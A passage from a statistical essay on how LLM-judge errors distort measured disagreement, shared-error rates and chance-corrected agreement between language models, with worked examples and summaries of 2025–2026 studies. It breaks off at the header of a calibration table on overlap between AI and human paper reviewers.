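This is a worst case, and judges that compare short answers with references usually do much better. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), a second grader re-marked five systems' answers to 150 questions and changed one verdict out of 750. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, three other judges re-marked 3,384 answers. Each agreed with the original verdicts on more than 98.7% of them, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. Both studies show that the ranking doesn't depend on which judge marks the answers, but the ranking could still be wrong, because judges that share an incomplete reference list will make many of the same false rejections.

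A more revealing case is *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks. Two judges gave pass-or-fail verdicts on the same 9,874 items:

| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

Qwen passed 88% and DeepSeek 82%, and in over 90% of their disagreements Qwen passed an answer that DeepSeek rejected. Yet the two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.96, and mostly neighbouring models changed places. Much of the difference between the judges seems to have been a shift that affected all the models about equally, which has little effect on their order.

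Rankings are less stable when the judge has no reference and has to choose the better of two responses. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-decide 4,000 contests between nine chatbots that users had already voted on. They compared the judges' rankings with the users' ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. The two larger Anthropic models matched the users less well than two cheaper judges did, so a stronger model doesn't guarantee a closer match. The study measures taste as much as error, and taste matters much less when judging whether two answers mean the same.

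Han and Kim also tested the common precaution of repeating a comparison with a judge from another company. The two best judges each reached the users' conclusion on 22 of 23 pairs of systems. Requiring them to agree did not improve this, because both were wrong about the same pair. The requirement helped only when one of the judges was bad, and then it gave a conclusion for just 8 of the 23 pairs.

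### Measured disagreement

The disagreement rate D follows from the same reasoning, but the judge now compares two predictions, so s and c are its sensitivity and specificity on pair verdicts. They may differ from its values on reference verdicts. The two models truly agree on a share 1 − D of the questions, and the judge wrongly separates 1 − s of those. They truly differ on a share D, and it correctly separates c of those. So

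measured disagreement = (1 − s)(1 − D) + cD.

If a judge correctly labels 95% of equivalent pairs (s = 0.95) and 98% of different pairs (c = 0.98), a true disagreement rate of 10% is measured as 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.045 + 0.098, or 14.3%. The judge adds 4.5 points of false disagreement and misses only 0.2 points of real disagreement.

False rejections raise the measured rate and false acceptances lower it. They balance when (1 − s)(1 − D) = (1 − c)D, which happens at

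D* = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − c)).

For this judge, D* = 0.05/0.07 = 71%. Below that, two models look more different than they are, and above it they look more alike:

| True disagreement | Measured disagreement | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | – |
| 2% | 6.9% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 42.2% | 1.1 |
| 71% | 71% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 88.7% | 0.99 |

Similar models are most likely to look too different, because nearly all their pairs of answers have the same meaning. The judge can falsely reject any of those pairs, and there are hardly any differing pairs on which false acceptances could offset the error. Two models that always agreed in meaning but never in wording would still appear to disagree on 5% of questions. Judge errors also make relative differences in disagreement look smaller. If one pair of models truly disagrees on 2% of questions and another on 4%, the measured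 rates are 6.9% and 8.7%, so the second rate appears only about a quarter higher when it is really double the first.

This matters when checking whether a new version of a model still answers like the old one. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) studies models compressed by storing their numbers with fewer bits. It points out that a model could score 75% before and after compression even if 15% of its answers went from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The study used multiple-choice tests, where a program can compare the answers. If the answers were free text and the judge above compared them, a compressed model that had changed 2% of its answers would seem to have changed almost 7%.

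The crossover D* depends on which kind of error the judge makes more often. With s = 0.98 and c = 0.90, D* is 17%, and a true disagreement rate of 40% is measured as 37.2%. The previous evidence on pair verdicts was mixed, and some judges overlooked differences that people thought substantial. A researcher can't tell which side of D* a result is on without measuring s and c on pairs of predictions.

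Counting identical strings as the same without running the judge is an easy way to reduce false disagreements between similar models. Suppose the models truly agree on 90 questions out of 100, and 60 of those have identical answers. If the judge rejects 5% of the other 30, it creates 1.5 false disagreements, compared with 4.5 if it rejected 5% of all 90. The measured disagreement rate falls from 14.3% to 11.3%. The reduction is smaller if the judge would have accepted all the identical strings anyway, which is likely.

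### Three ways to measure disagreement

A study that already has reference verdicts can estimate disagreement without comparing the predictions with each other. Whether this is a good method depends on how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

Under the **reference verdicts only** method, two models disagree if the judge accepts one answer and rejects the other. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares people and image-recognition networks this way, recording only whether each response was right or wrong, however many options there were. If the picture shows a cat, a person who says "bear" and a network that says "dog" count as agreeing. This suits the paper's question of whether people and networks find the same pictures hard, but it doesn't measure D because it can't tell different wrong answers apart. Two models that fail on the same 30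 questions out of 100 and always give different wrong answers would have a measured disagreement rate of 0% and a true rate of 30%.

A study can measure disagreement from pair verdicts alone by having the judge compare two models' predictions on every question and counting the "different" verdicts. This method needs no reference answers, and it can detect differences between two wrong answers or two right ones. With two models, each question has only one verdict, so no other verdict can contradict it. If the study also reports accuracy, verdicts can conflict because the judge may accept both predictions as correct but call them different, or accept only one but call them the same. With three or more models, the pair verdicts can also contradict one another.

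The **combined rule** starts from the reference verdicts. If the judge accepted both predictions, they count as the same, and if it accepted only one, they count as different. The study asks for a pair verdict only if the judge rejected both. The five possible outcomes match the five ways to group two predictions and a reference answer, so a contradictory triad is impossible. (With three models that are all wrong, the three pair verdicts can still conflict.) However, the rule can hide errors because the study never asks the judge to compare two accepted predictions. The judge might have called them different, which would have been a sign that something was wrong.

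Suppose that, of 100 questions, both models are right on 70 and exactly one is right on 10. Both are wrong on the other 20, with the same wrong answer on 12 and different ones on 8. The true disagreement rate is 10 + 8 = 18%. If errors are independent, the expected results are as follows:

| | Reference verdicts only | Pair verdicts only | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 10.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
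| s = 0.95 and c = 0.98 on all verdicts | 16.8% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| As above, but s = c = 0.99 on reference verdicts | 11.6% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Number of verdicts | 200 | 100 | about 220 |

In the second row, the combined rule does worst. When both models are right, it relies on two reference verdicts, and falsely rejecting only one of the two answers creates a disagreement. This happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time, whereas a single pair verdict is wrong 5% of the time. On 70 questions, that makes 6.7 false disagreements compared with 3.5. The reference-only figure of 16.8% looks accurate only because it includes the same 6.7 false disagreements, which happen to offset most of the 8 real ones that the rule can't detect.

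The combined rule helps if the judge is clearly better at reference verdicts, as the last comparison shows. As a rough guide, the judge's false-rejection rate on reference verdicts should be less than half its rate on pair verdicts. Dependence between errors can also help. If both models give a pen name that the judge doesn't recognise, it will probably reject both answers but match them with each other, so the measured disagreement is correct. The 25.3% is therefore probably too pessimistic for models that word their answers alike.

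Another weakness of the combined rule is that it assumes two accepted answers must agree. As earlier examples showed, this assumption fails when a question has several right answers, or when the standard is one-directional or allows a margin of error. In these cases the study needs a pair verdict even when the judge has accepted both predictions.

### Limits that accuracy sets on disagreement

If each question has one right answer, two models' accuracies a and b restrict how much they can disagree. Let x be the share of questions that both get right. The rest divide up as follows:

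- Only the first model is right on a − x.
- Only the second is right on b − x.
- Both are wrong on 1 − a − b + x.

None of these shares can be negative, so x is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a + b − 1. Rababah and colleagues prove these limits and note that two models that are each 60% accurate could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions.

The limits on D follow. The models must disagree wherever exactly one is right, which is a + b − 2x of the questions. This is smallest when x is as large as possible, and then it equals the difference between the accuracies. The models can't disagree where both are right, so D is at most 1 − x, and this is largest when x is as small as possible. Therefore

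|a − b| ≤ D ≤ min(1, 2 − a − b).

| Accuracies | Both right | Lowest possible D | Highest possible D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 90–95% | 0% | 10% |
| 90% and 85% | 75–85% | 5% | 25% |
| 80% and 60% | 40–60% | 20% | 60% |
| 60% and 60% | 20–60% | 0% | 80% |
| 40% and 30% | 0–30% | 10% | 100% |

Because of the lower limit, models with very different accuracies must disagree, whatever else they have in common. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers have used the measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed to compare such systems, even though they can't score high on it.

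Readers can use these limits to check published results from the reported figures alone. Suppose a study reports accuracies of 96% and 94%, based on reference verdicts, and a disagreement rate of 14%, based on pair verdicts. Two models with those accuracies can differ on at most 10% of questions, so the three figures can't all be right. The judge accepted both predictions on at least 90% of the questions but called at most 86% of the pairs "same", so on at least 4% it contradicted itself by accepting both predictions and calling them different. Similarly, a disagreement rate below |a − b| would prove that the judge sometimes accepted one prediction, rejected the other and called them the same.

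An impossible result can have causes other than judge errors. If questions have several right answers, two correct predictions can differ, so the upper limit no longer holds. The figures may also come from different sets of questions, for example if the study dropped refusals when computing accuracy but kept them when comparing predictions.

Passing the check means little unless both models are very accurate. If two models are each 60% accurate, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 80% of questions, and no plausible amount of judge error would push the measured rate outside that range. The check is most useful for strong, similar models, and these are also the models whose disagreement a judge exaggerates most.

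### Disagreement without a judge

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice answers. They counted how often two models chose different options in existing answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro and 448 from GPQA. A program can do this without judging meaning, so s and c are effectively 1.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of models | 16–76% | 17–70% |
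| Models above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

Even among the leading models, the pair that agreed most on MMLU-Pro chose different options on 16% of the questions. Yang and Wang conclude that models with similar scores get different questions right. That is likely, but the disagreement rate alone doesn't establish it, because two models could be right on the same questions and differ only in their wrong options. They also argue that the differences aren't random noise, because the prompts were fixed and the models always chose their most probable output. This rules out luck in sampling, but a model might still have been almost undecided between two options and have switched if the prompt had been worded differently.

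The paper focuses more on researchers' use of language models to label data, and shows that disagreement between models can change a study's findings. Eight models re-marked pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The original study, which used human markers, estimated an effect of 0.44. The models' marks gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.35. In a study of whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, labels from two of the eight models reversed the finding.

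A simulation in the same paper shows how this can happen with accurate models. It set the true effect of a drug on a side effect at 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was right 94% of the time but missed 25% of the side effects in treated patients and 1% in untreated patients, and its estimate was 0.37. A third, also right 94% of the time, mostly missed side effects in untreated patients and gave an estimate of 1.43. The two more accurate labellers gave worse estimates because their errors fell unequally on the two groups, the same mechanism that reversed the ranking of models A and B.

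If someone repeated the MMLU-Pro comparison with free-text answers, the judge's errors would account for only part of the change in disagreement rates. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.98, true disagreement rates of 16% and 38% would be measured as 19.9% and 40.3%. The lower rate rises more, as expected for similar models.

But removing the options would also change the true rates, because models are right less often without them. When Chandak and colleagues converted the GPQA-Diamond questions that make sense without their options to free text, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best reached only 60%. The ranking also changed, as some small commercial chat models rose and some open models fell. Lower accuracy allows more disagreement. Wrong answers can also vary more, because two models that don't know the answer no longer have to choose from the same short list.

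An invented example suggests how much of a measured rise in disagreement could come from the judge. Two models answer 100 questions, first as multiple choice and then in free text. On multiple choice, each scores 75%. Both are right on 65 questions, exactly one is right on 20, and they choose different wrong options on 6 of the remaining 15, so the disagreement rate D is 26%. In free text, each scores 60%. Both are right on 48 questions, exactly one is right on 24, and they give different wrong answers on 20 of the remaining 28, so D is 44%. Measured with the judge, however, D in free text is 45.9%. Of the measured increase of almost 20 points, 18 are real and about 2 come from the judge's errors.

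The questions would also differ, because Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of MMLU-Pro. A researcher would therefore learn little about the models or the judge by comparing a free-text figure of 45% with Yang and Wang's 16–38%. A fair comparison would require recomputing the multiple-choice rate on the remaining questions, using the same models, and having people label a sample of the free-text pairs.

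## Shared wrong answers and agreement beyond chance

Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the extra two models don't improve accuracy. Anyone who combines models, or uses one model to check another, needs to know whether they fail on the same questions and in the same way.

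Shared mistakes also matter to the people whom models assess. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm ranked résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

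The disagreement rate D is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because when two accurate models agree, both are usually right. Researchers use two other kinds of measure for these mistakes.

### The shared-error rate and Cohen's kappa

The shared-error rate is how often the two models give the same wrong answer, counting only the questions that both get wrong.

Chance-corrected agreement covers all the questions, but subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models would reach anyway. Cohen's kappa does this with the same formula as Scott's pi:

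(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here it is for two models on 100 invented questions, counting only whether each answer is right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 62 | 18 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 |

- Observed agreement is (62 + 12)/100 = 0.74.
- A is right on 80% of questions and B on 70%. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, so expected agreement is 0.62.
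- Kappa is (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.32.

Geirhos and colleagues used this measure, which counts all 12 joint failures as agreement. If the models gave the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12, the shared-error rate would be 50%, but kappa would be 0.32 no matter how many of the wrong answers matched.

### Evidence from multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues calculated shared-error rates from the published answers behind two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, called HELM, by Stanford:

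| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average shared-error rate | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, nine of them wrong, while HELM's questions have four options.

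Some pairs shared wrong answers far more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. In the Hugging Face data, the shared-error rate was about 7 points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, when other recorded features were equal. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

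Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a chance-corrected measure called CAPA. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities they give to the right option, and let k be the number of options in a question. Then

O = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o),

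E = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

CAPA = (O − E)/(1 − E).

O is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one according to its probabilities. E is what O would be for unrelated models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. When only the chosen letters are available, each chosen option gets a probability of 1. In the invented example, with four options per question and 6 identical wrong answers, O is 0.68, E is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58, and CAPA is 0.24. CAPA would be 0.38 if all 12 wrong answers were identical and 0.10 if none were.

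Comparing probabilities rather than chosen answers helps with near-ties. Two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 between two options have almost identical predictions, yet they choose different answers. However, an unsure model gets less than full agreement even when compared with itself, so CAPA could rise as models become more confident, even if their chosen answers stay the same. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, which reduces this concern.

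They also explain why they computed expected agreement from each model's own accuracy, as Cohen's kappa does, and not from the average of the two, as Scott's pi does. Their illustration has one pair of models with accuracies of 20% and 80% and another with 50% each, answering two-option questions. If both pairs agree equally often, the first pair's agreement is more surprising, but pi gives both the same score. (They set the agreement at 50%, which the first pair can't reach, since those two models must differ on at least 60% of questions. At 40%, kappa is 0.12 for the first pair and −0.20 for the second, while pi is −0.20 for both, so the argument survives.)

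To measure the trend, they used 130 models and two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, and more steeply among models trained to follow instructions. For example, CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 after instruction training.

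In a separate experiment, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing reference answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between mark and CAPA averaged 0.84. This is partly because stronger models tend to resemble strong judges and also deserve higher marks, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

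Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so a program could measure shared errors by comparing answer letters, without an equivalence judge. Goel and colleagues restricted the comparison to multiple choice because they considered the science of evaluating free text still unsettled.

### What free text adds

When answers are free text, a judge has to decide which ones are wrong before checking whether the wrong answers match. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 870, exactly one is right on 80, and both are wrong on 50. They give the same wrong answer on 15 of those 50, so the true shared-error rate is 30%.

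Now suppose the judge also rejects 17 right answers that both models phrased alike, perhaps because it doesn't recognise a pen name or because the reference list is incomplete. It then matches the two answers with each other, correctly, and each of these questions enters the count as a shared error:

| | Both "wrong" | Same "wrong" answer | Shared-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 50 | 15 | 30% |
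| 17 shared right answers rejected | 67 | 32 | 48% |
| 6 shared wrong answers split | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| Both kinds of error | 67 | 26 | 39% |

The 17 questions are only 2% of the 870 that both models got right, and they lower each model's measured accuracy by 1.7 points. They affect the shared-error rate much more, because its denominator is small and all 17 count in both the numerator and the denominator. More than half of the apparent shared errors are questions that both models answered correctly.

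The error in the third row has the opposite effect. The judge correctly rejects both answers but wrongly treats them as different in meaning, as could happen with the two descriptions of Buzz Aldrin. If it makes this error on 6 of the 15 shared wrong answers, the measured rate falls to 18%. With both kinds of error, the rate is 39%, which is closer to the truth than 48%, but only because the errors partly cancel.

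False acceptances also change the rate. If 5 of the 15 shared wrong answers are near misses that the judge accepts from both models, those 5 questions are no longer counted, and the rate falls from 15/50 = 30% to 10/45 = 22%.

Rejected right answers inflate the shared-error rate most for accurate models, because they have more right answers for the judge to reject and fewer real errors, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the total. Suppose a weaker pair than the one above is jointly right on 300 questions and jointly wrong on 500, with the same wrong answer on 150. Its true shared-error rate is also 30%. If the judge again rejects 2% of the shared right answers, it adds 6 questions to both the shared errors and the joint errors, and the measured rate is 156/506 = 31%. The more accurate pair's measured rate is 48%, so the rate would appear to rise with accuracy. Kim and colleagues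 and Goel and colleagues found a trend in that direction with fixed options, where no judge could have caused it, but in a free-text study the judge could produce the whole trend.

### Judge errors inside a chance correction

A chance correction subtracts expected agreement, but it doesn't remove judge errors. It can even magnify them, because it divides by 1 − E.

For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues recommend a simpler form of their measure, in which E is the product of the two models' accuracies. They reason that two unrelated models have almost no chance of giving the same wrong answer when they can write anything. If two models are each 90% accurate and truly agree on 90% of questions, E is 0.81 and the score is 0.09/0.19 = 0.47.

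At this level of agreement, the judge from the earlier example (s = 0.95 and c = 0.98 on pair verdicts) measures agreement as 85.7%. The 4.5 points of false splits lower the score by 0.045/0.19 = 0.24, and the 0.2 points of false matches raise it by 0.01, so the score falls by about half, to 0.25. For two models that are each 50% accurate, E is 0.25, so the divisor is 0.75 instead of 0.19, and each point of false agreement or disagreement would move the score about a quarter as much.

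This assumes that the accuracies are correct. If they also come from a judge, E changes as well:

| Reference verdicts | Measured agreement | Measured accuracy | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 85.7% | 90.0% | 0.810 | 0.25 |
| s = c = 0.99 | 85.7% | 89.2% | 0.796 | 0.30 |
| s = 0.95, c = 0.98 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 0.734 | 0.46 |

The worst set of reference verdicts gives the score closest to the true 0.47. The judge has underestimated both the agreement and the accuracies. Lower accuracies reduce the expected agreement that is subtracted, which offsets the underestimated agreement. A researcher who improved only the reference verdicts would therefore make the score less accurate. The offset is also unreliable, because it depends on error rates that happen to be similar on two different tasks.

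### What counts as chance

Even if every verdict is correct, measured agreement beyond chance depends on how often unrelated models are assumed to agree. The chance rates in Kim and colleagues' study assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but test writers usually try to include at least one tempting wrong option. Suppose that on each four-option question, one wrong option drew three quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest evenly. Two models that erred independently would then choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time. That is almost exactly the average on HELM, where the assumed chance rate was 33%.

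Difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose two models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each remaining question right. Both models are then 75% accurate. They are both right or both wrong on 75% of questions, but their accuracies alone predict 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so kappa is 0.33. This score is above 0 only because the same questions are easy for both models. A baseline calculated separately for easy and hard questions would predict 75% agreement and give a score of 0.

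Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters on the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and Kim and colleagues' study, so the challenge comes partly from inside.) "Monoculture" here means that models agree more than they should if they were independent. The paper borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is

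Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, aᵢ sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every option of every question as a separate item, so the baseline could also allow for tempting wrong options. They then measured how far models' remaining errors, those the baseline hadn't predicted, went together.

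The correlations between models were strongly positive when difficulty was left out, much as in the earlier studies. Including difficulty shrank them substantially and made some slightly negative.

Nobody knows a question's difficulty independently of who answers it, so Jo and colleagues' method infers it from the models' own results. A question that every model misses for some shared reason therefore looks like a hard question, which is why they don't conclude that the earlier studies had found only hard questions. When they ran the analysis on OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among them shrank to noise, although these models probably have much in common. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers, so the method works worst on the most uniform sets of models.

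They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. At the extreme, a baseline that gives each model its own chance of success on each question leaves no agreement unexplained. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary. Someone studying whether models share training data might want to discount agreement caused by the difficulty of the questions. But an applicant rejected by 20 firms has no reason to care whether the firms' models shared a flaw or the résumé was hard for all of them to read.

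In the Hugging Face data, models fell into two clusters along a second ability dimension. The clusters matched developers and model families better than they matched subjects such as mathematics, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists in that data. They do not decide whether it exists in the HELM data.

They also state that it is not yet clear what baseline would suit free text. The baseline from Goel and colleagues treats accidental agreement on a wrong answer as practically impossible, which seems too strong. For example, many wrong answers to a question about the capital of Australia will be "Sydney". Under that baseline, every common misconception that models repeat counts as a similarity particular to those models.

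If the reference list for a question is out of date, the judge rejects nearly every model's answer and the question looks extremely hard. A difficulty adjustment would then discount the false shared errors along with any real ones. That might improve the estimate, but it would also hide the faulty reference.

### The dispute over open-ended answers

Many requests have no right answer, so neither accuracy nor a shared-error rate applies. Researchers can still ask whether models give suspiciously similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that they do, after sampling 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They reported detailed results for 25 models.

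They compared responses by the cosine similarity of sentence vectors from an OpenAI model. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some matches were exact, as when two Qwen models produced the same three-part motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the responses reportedly formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

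In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object mainly to using random pairs of responses as the baseline. Two random responses usually answer different requests, so one might describe an invented religion and the other the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible replies to the same request would be more alike than that, whether people or models wrote them. A fairer baseline is a pair of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

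Jiang and colleagues shared responses from 43 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs among them in two ways. They clustered the vectors for 50 requests, and they had a language model label the main idea of each response for 15 requests:

| | Responses to different requests | Same request, different ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Median similarity | about 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Pairs above 0.8 | about 0.05% | 20% to 32% |

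Jiang and colleagues in effect used 0.8 as a threshold for convergence. As a test of equivalence, that threshold would match 20% to 32% of pairs that express different ideas, a specificity of only 0.68 to 0.80.

The corrected baseline doesn't fully explain the high scores of same-request pairs. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of these pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Even if the threshold never missed a shared idea, between 43% and 52% of the pairs would have to share one to reach 61.2%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 61.2% comes from pairs written by the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. Some of the gap may therefore reflect each model's own style.

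The two sides are closer on the time metaphors than the criticism first suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, compared with 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving in the original data. "Two clusters" is therefore a poor description of the original data, but one image in 90% of responses is little evidence of variety. Two responses drawn at random from that data would both include a river about 81% of the time. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a favorable example for the original claim.

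One weakness of the labels is that they come from a single language model. Schaeffer and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that using language models to rate one another's similarity is circular.

### Comparing models with people

Neither study measured how alike people's answers are, which is the obvious baseline. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

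*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people in several languages. On the same prompts, average similarity was 0.657 between people's answers and 0.857 between responses from one model. Comparisons between different models are more informative, because asking one model repeatedly isn't much like asking different people once. Most pairs of different models also gave more similar answers than people did, except in Basque, where the human answers were more similar than the models' answers. These figures supply the missing human baseline, but they are still cosine similarities, so a shared style of writing may account for part of the difference.

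In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared selections of sentences instead of wording. They used 120 web documents in which readers had highlighted sentences for their own purposes, asked 18 models to rank the same sentences by importance, and treated each model's top fifth as its selection. This required no judge because whether two selections include the same sentence can be checked directly.

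On a typical document with 14 of 70 sentences selected, two human readers had 4.1 selected sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of that overlap comes from a shared preference for sentences of a certain length or position. After subtracting it, excess agreement was 0.040 for readers and 0.203 for those two models. The median over all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the human level, and pairs of the smallest models reached 0.041.

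An earlier version of the chance correction had a flaw that put two pairs of simple, non-AI selection methods above the human level of agreement, which would have suggested that any two algorithms agree more than people do. The result also depends on how the researchers match the sizes of the selections. They kept each model's highest-ranked sentences but a random subset of each reader's highlights. Using a random subset for the models too roughly halved the gap between models and readers.

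Repeating this comparison with free-text ideas requires an equivalence judge, which may not be equally accurate on people and models. Suppose 40% of pairs truly share an idea in both groups, and the judge's specificity is 0.98 for both. Models tend to use similar wording, while people's wording varies more, so the judge might recognise 95% of the models' shared ideas but only 75% of the people's. It would then report 39.2% agreement for models and 31.2% for people, a gap of 8 points even though the true rate is the same.

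## Correcting measured rates with human-labelled pairs

A researcher who knows how often the judge wrongly says two answers match, and how often it wrongly says they differ, can calculate the true rate of matching answers from the measured one. The researcher estimates these error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of pairs, called the calibration set.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

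Let p be the measured share of "same" verdicts and θ the share of pairs that really mean the same. As with measured accuracy,

p = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts 1 − c, the share of pairs that the judge would call "same" if none matched. Dividing by Youden's J then undoes the shrinking that judge errors cause. For a disagreement rate, the same algebra gives D = (d − (1 − s))/(s + c − 1), where d is the measured share of "different" verdicts. The earlier judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.98 measured a true disagreement rate of 10% as 14.3%, and the formula corrects this to (0.143 − 0.05)/0.93 = 10%.

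In practice s and c are only estimates, so sampling error enters both through the judged pairs and through the labelled ones. If n is the number of judged pairs, m₁ the number of labelled pairs that people call "same" and m₀ the number they call "different", *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate as roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

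A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. The paper also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating s and c, so that a perfect record on a few labels doesn't count as certainty.

Suppose the 200 invented pairs from the first section (s = 0.90, c = 0.95) serve as the calibration set for 1,000 new pairs, of which the judge calls 560 "same". The corrected rate is (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 60%, ± 5.7 points. An interval based on the verdicts alone would be 56% ± 3.1 points, which excludes 60%. Judging a million new pairs would shrink the corrected margin only to 4.4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

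If those 200 labels came from a random sample, they could also estimate the rate without a judge, with a margin of 6.8 points. The judge therefore improves the estimate less than one might hope, and sometimes not at all. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the corrected judge gives a tighter estimate than the labels alone, assuming unlimited judged pairs. If s and c are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. If both are 0.95, the true rate must also be between 6% and 94%, so for two similar models that disagree on 3% of questions, the labels alone would give a tighter estimate. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses, was good enough to improve on the labels.

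### Overlap between AI and human reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the correction to find out how often reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with up to three published human reviews of each. Agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same manuscripts. The researchers split every review into single criticisms and called two criticisms similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, whatever evidence they cited. That left 65,704 pairs to compare, so GPT-5.4 did the judging, and 164 labelled pairs served to calibrate it:

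| | Judge: similar | Judge: not similar | Total |
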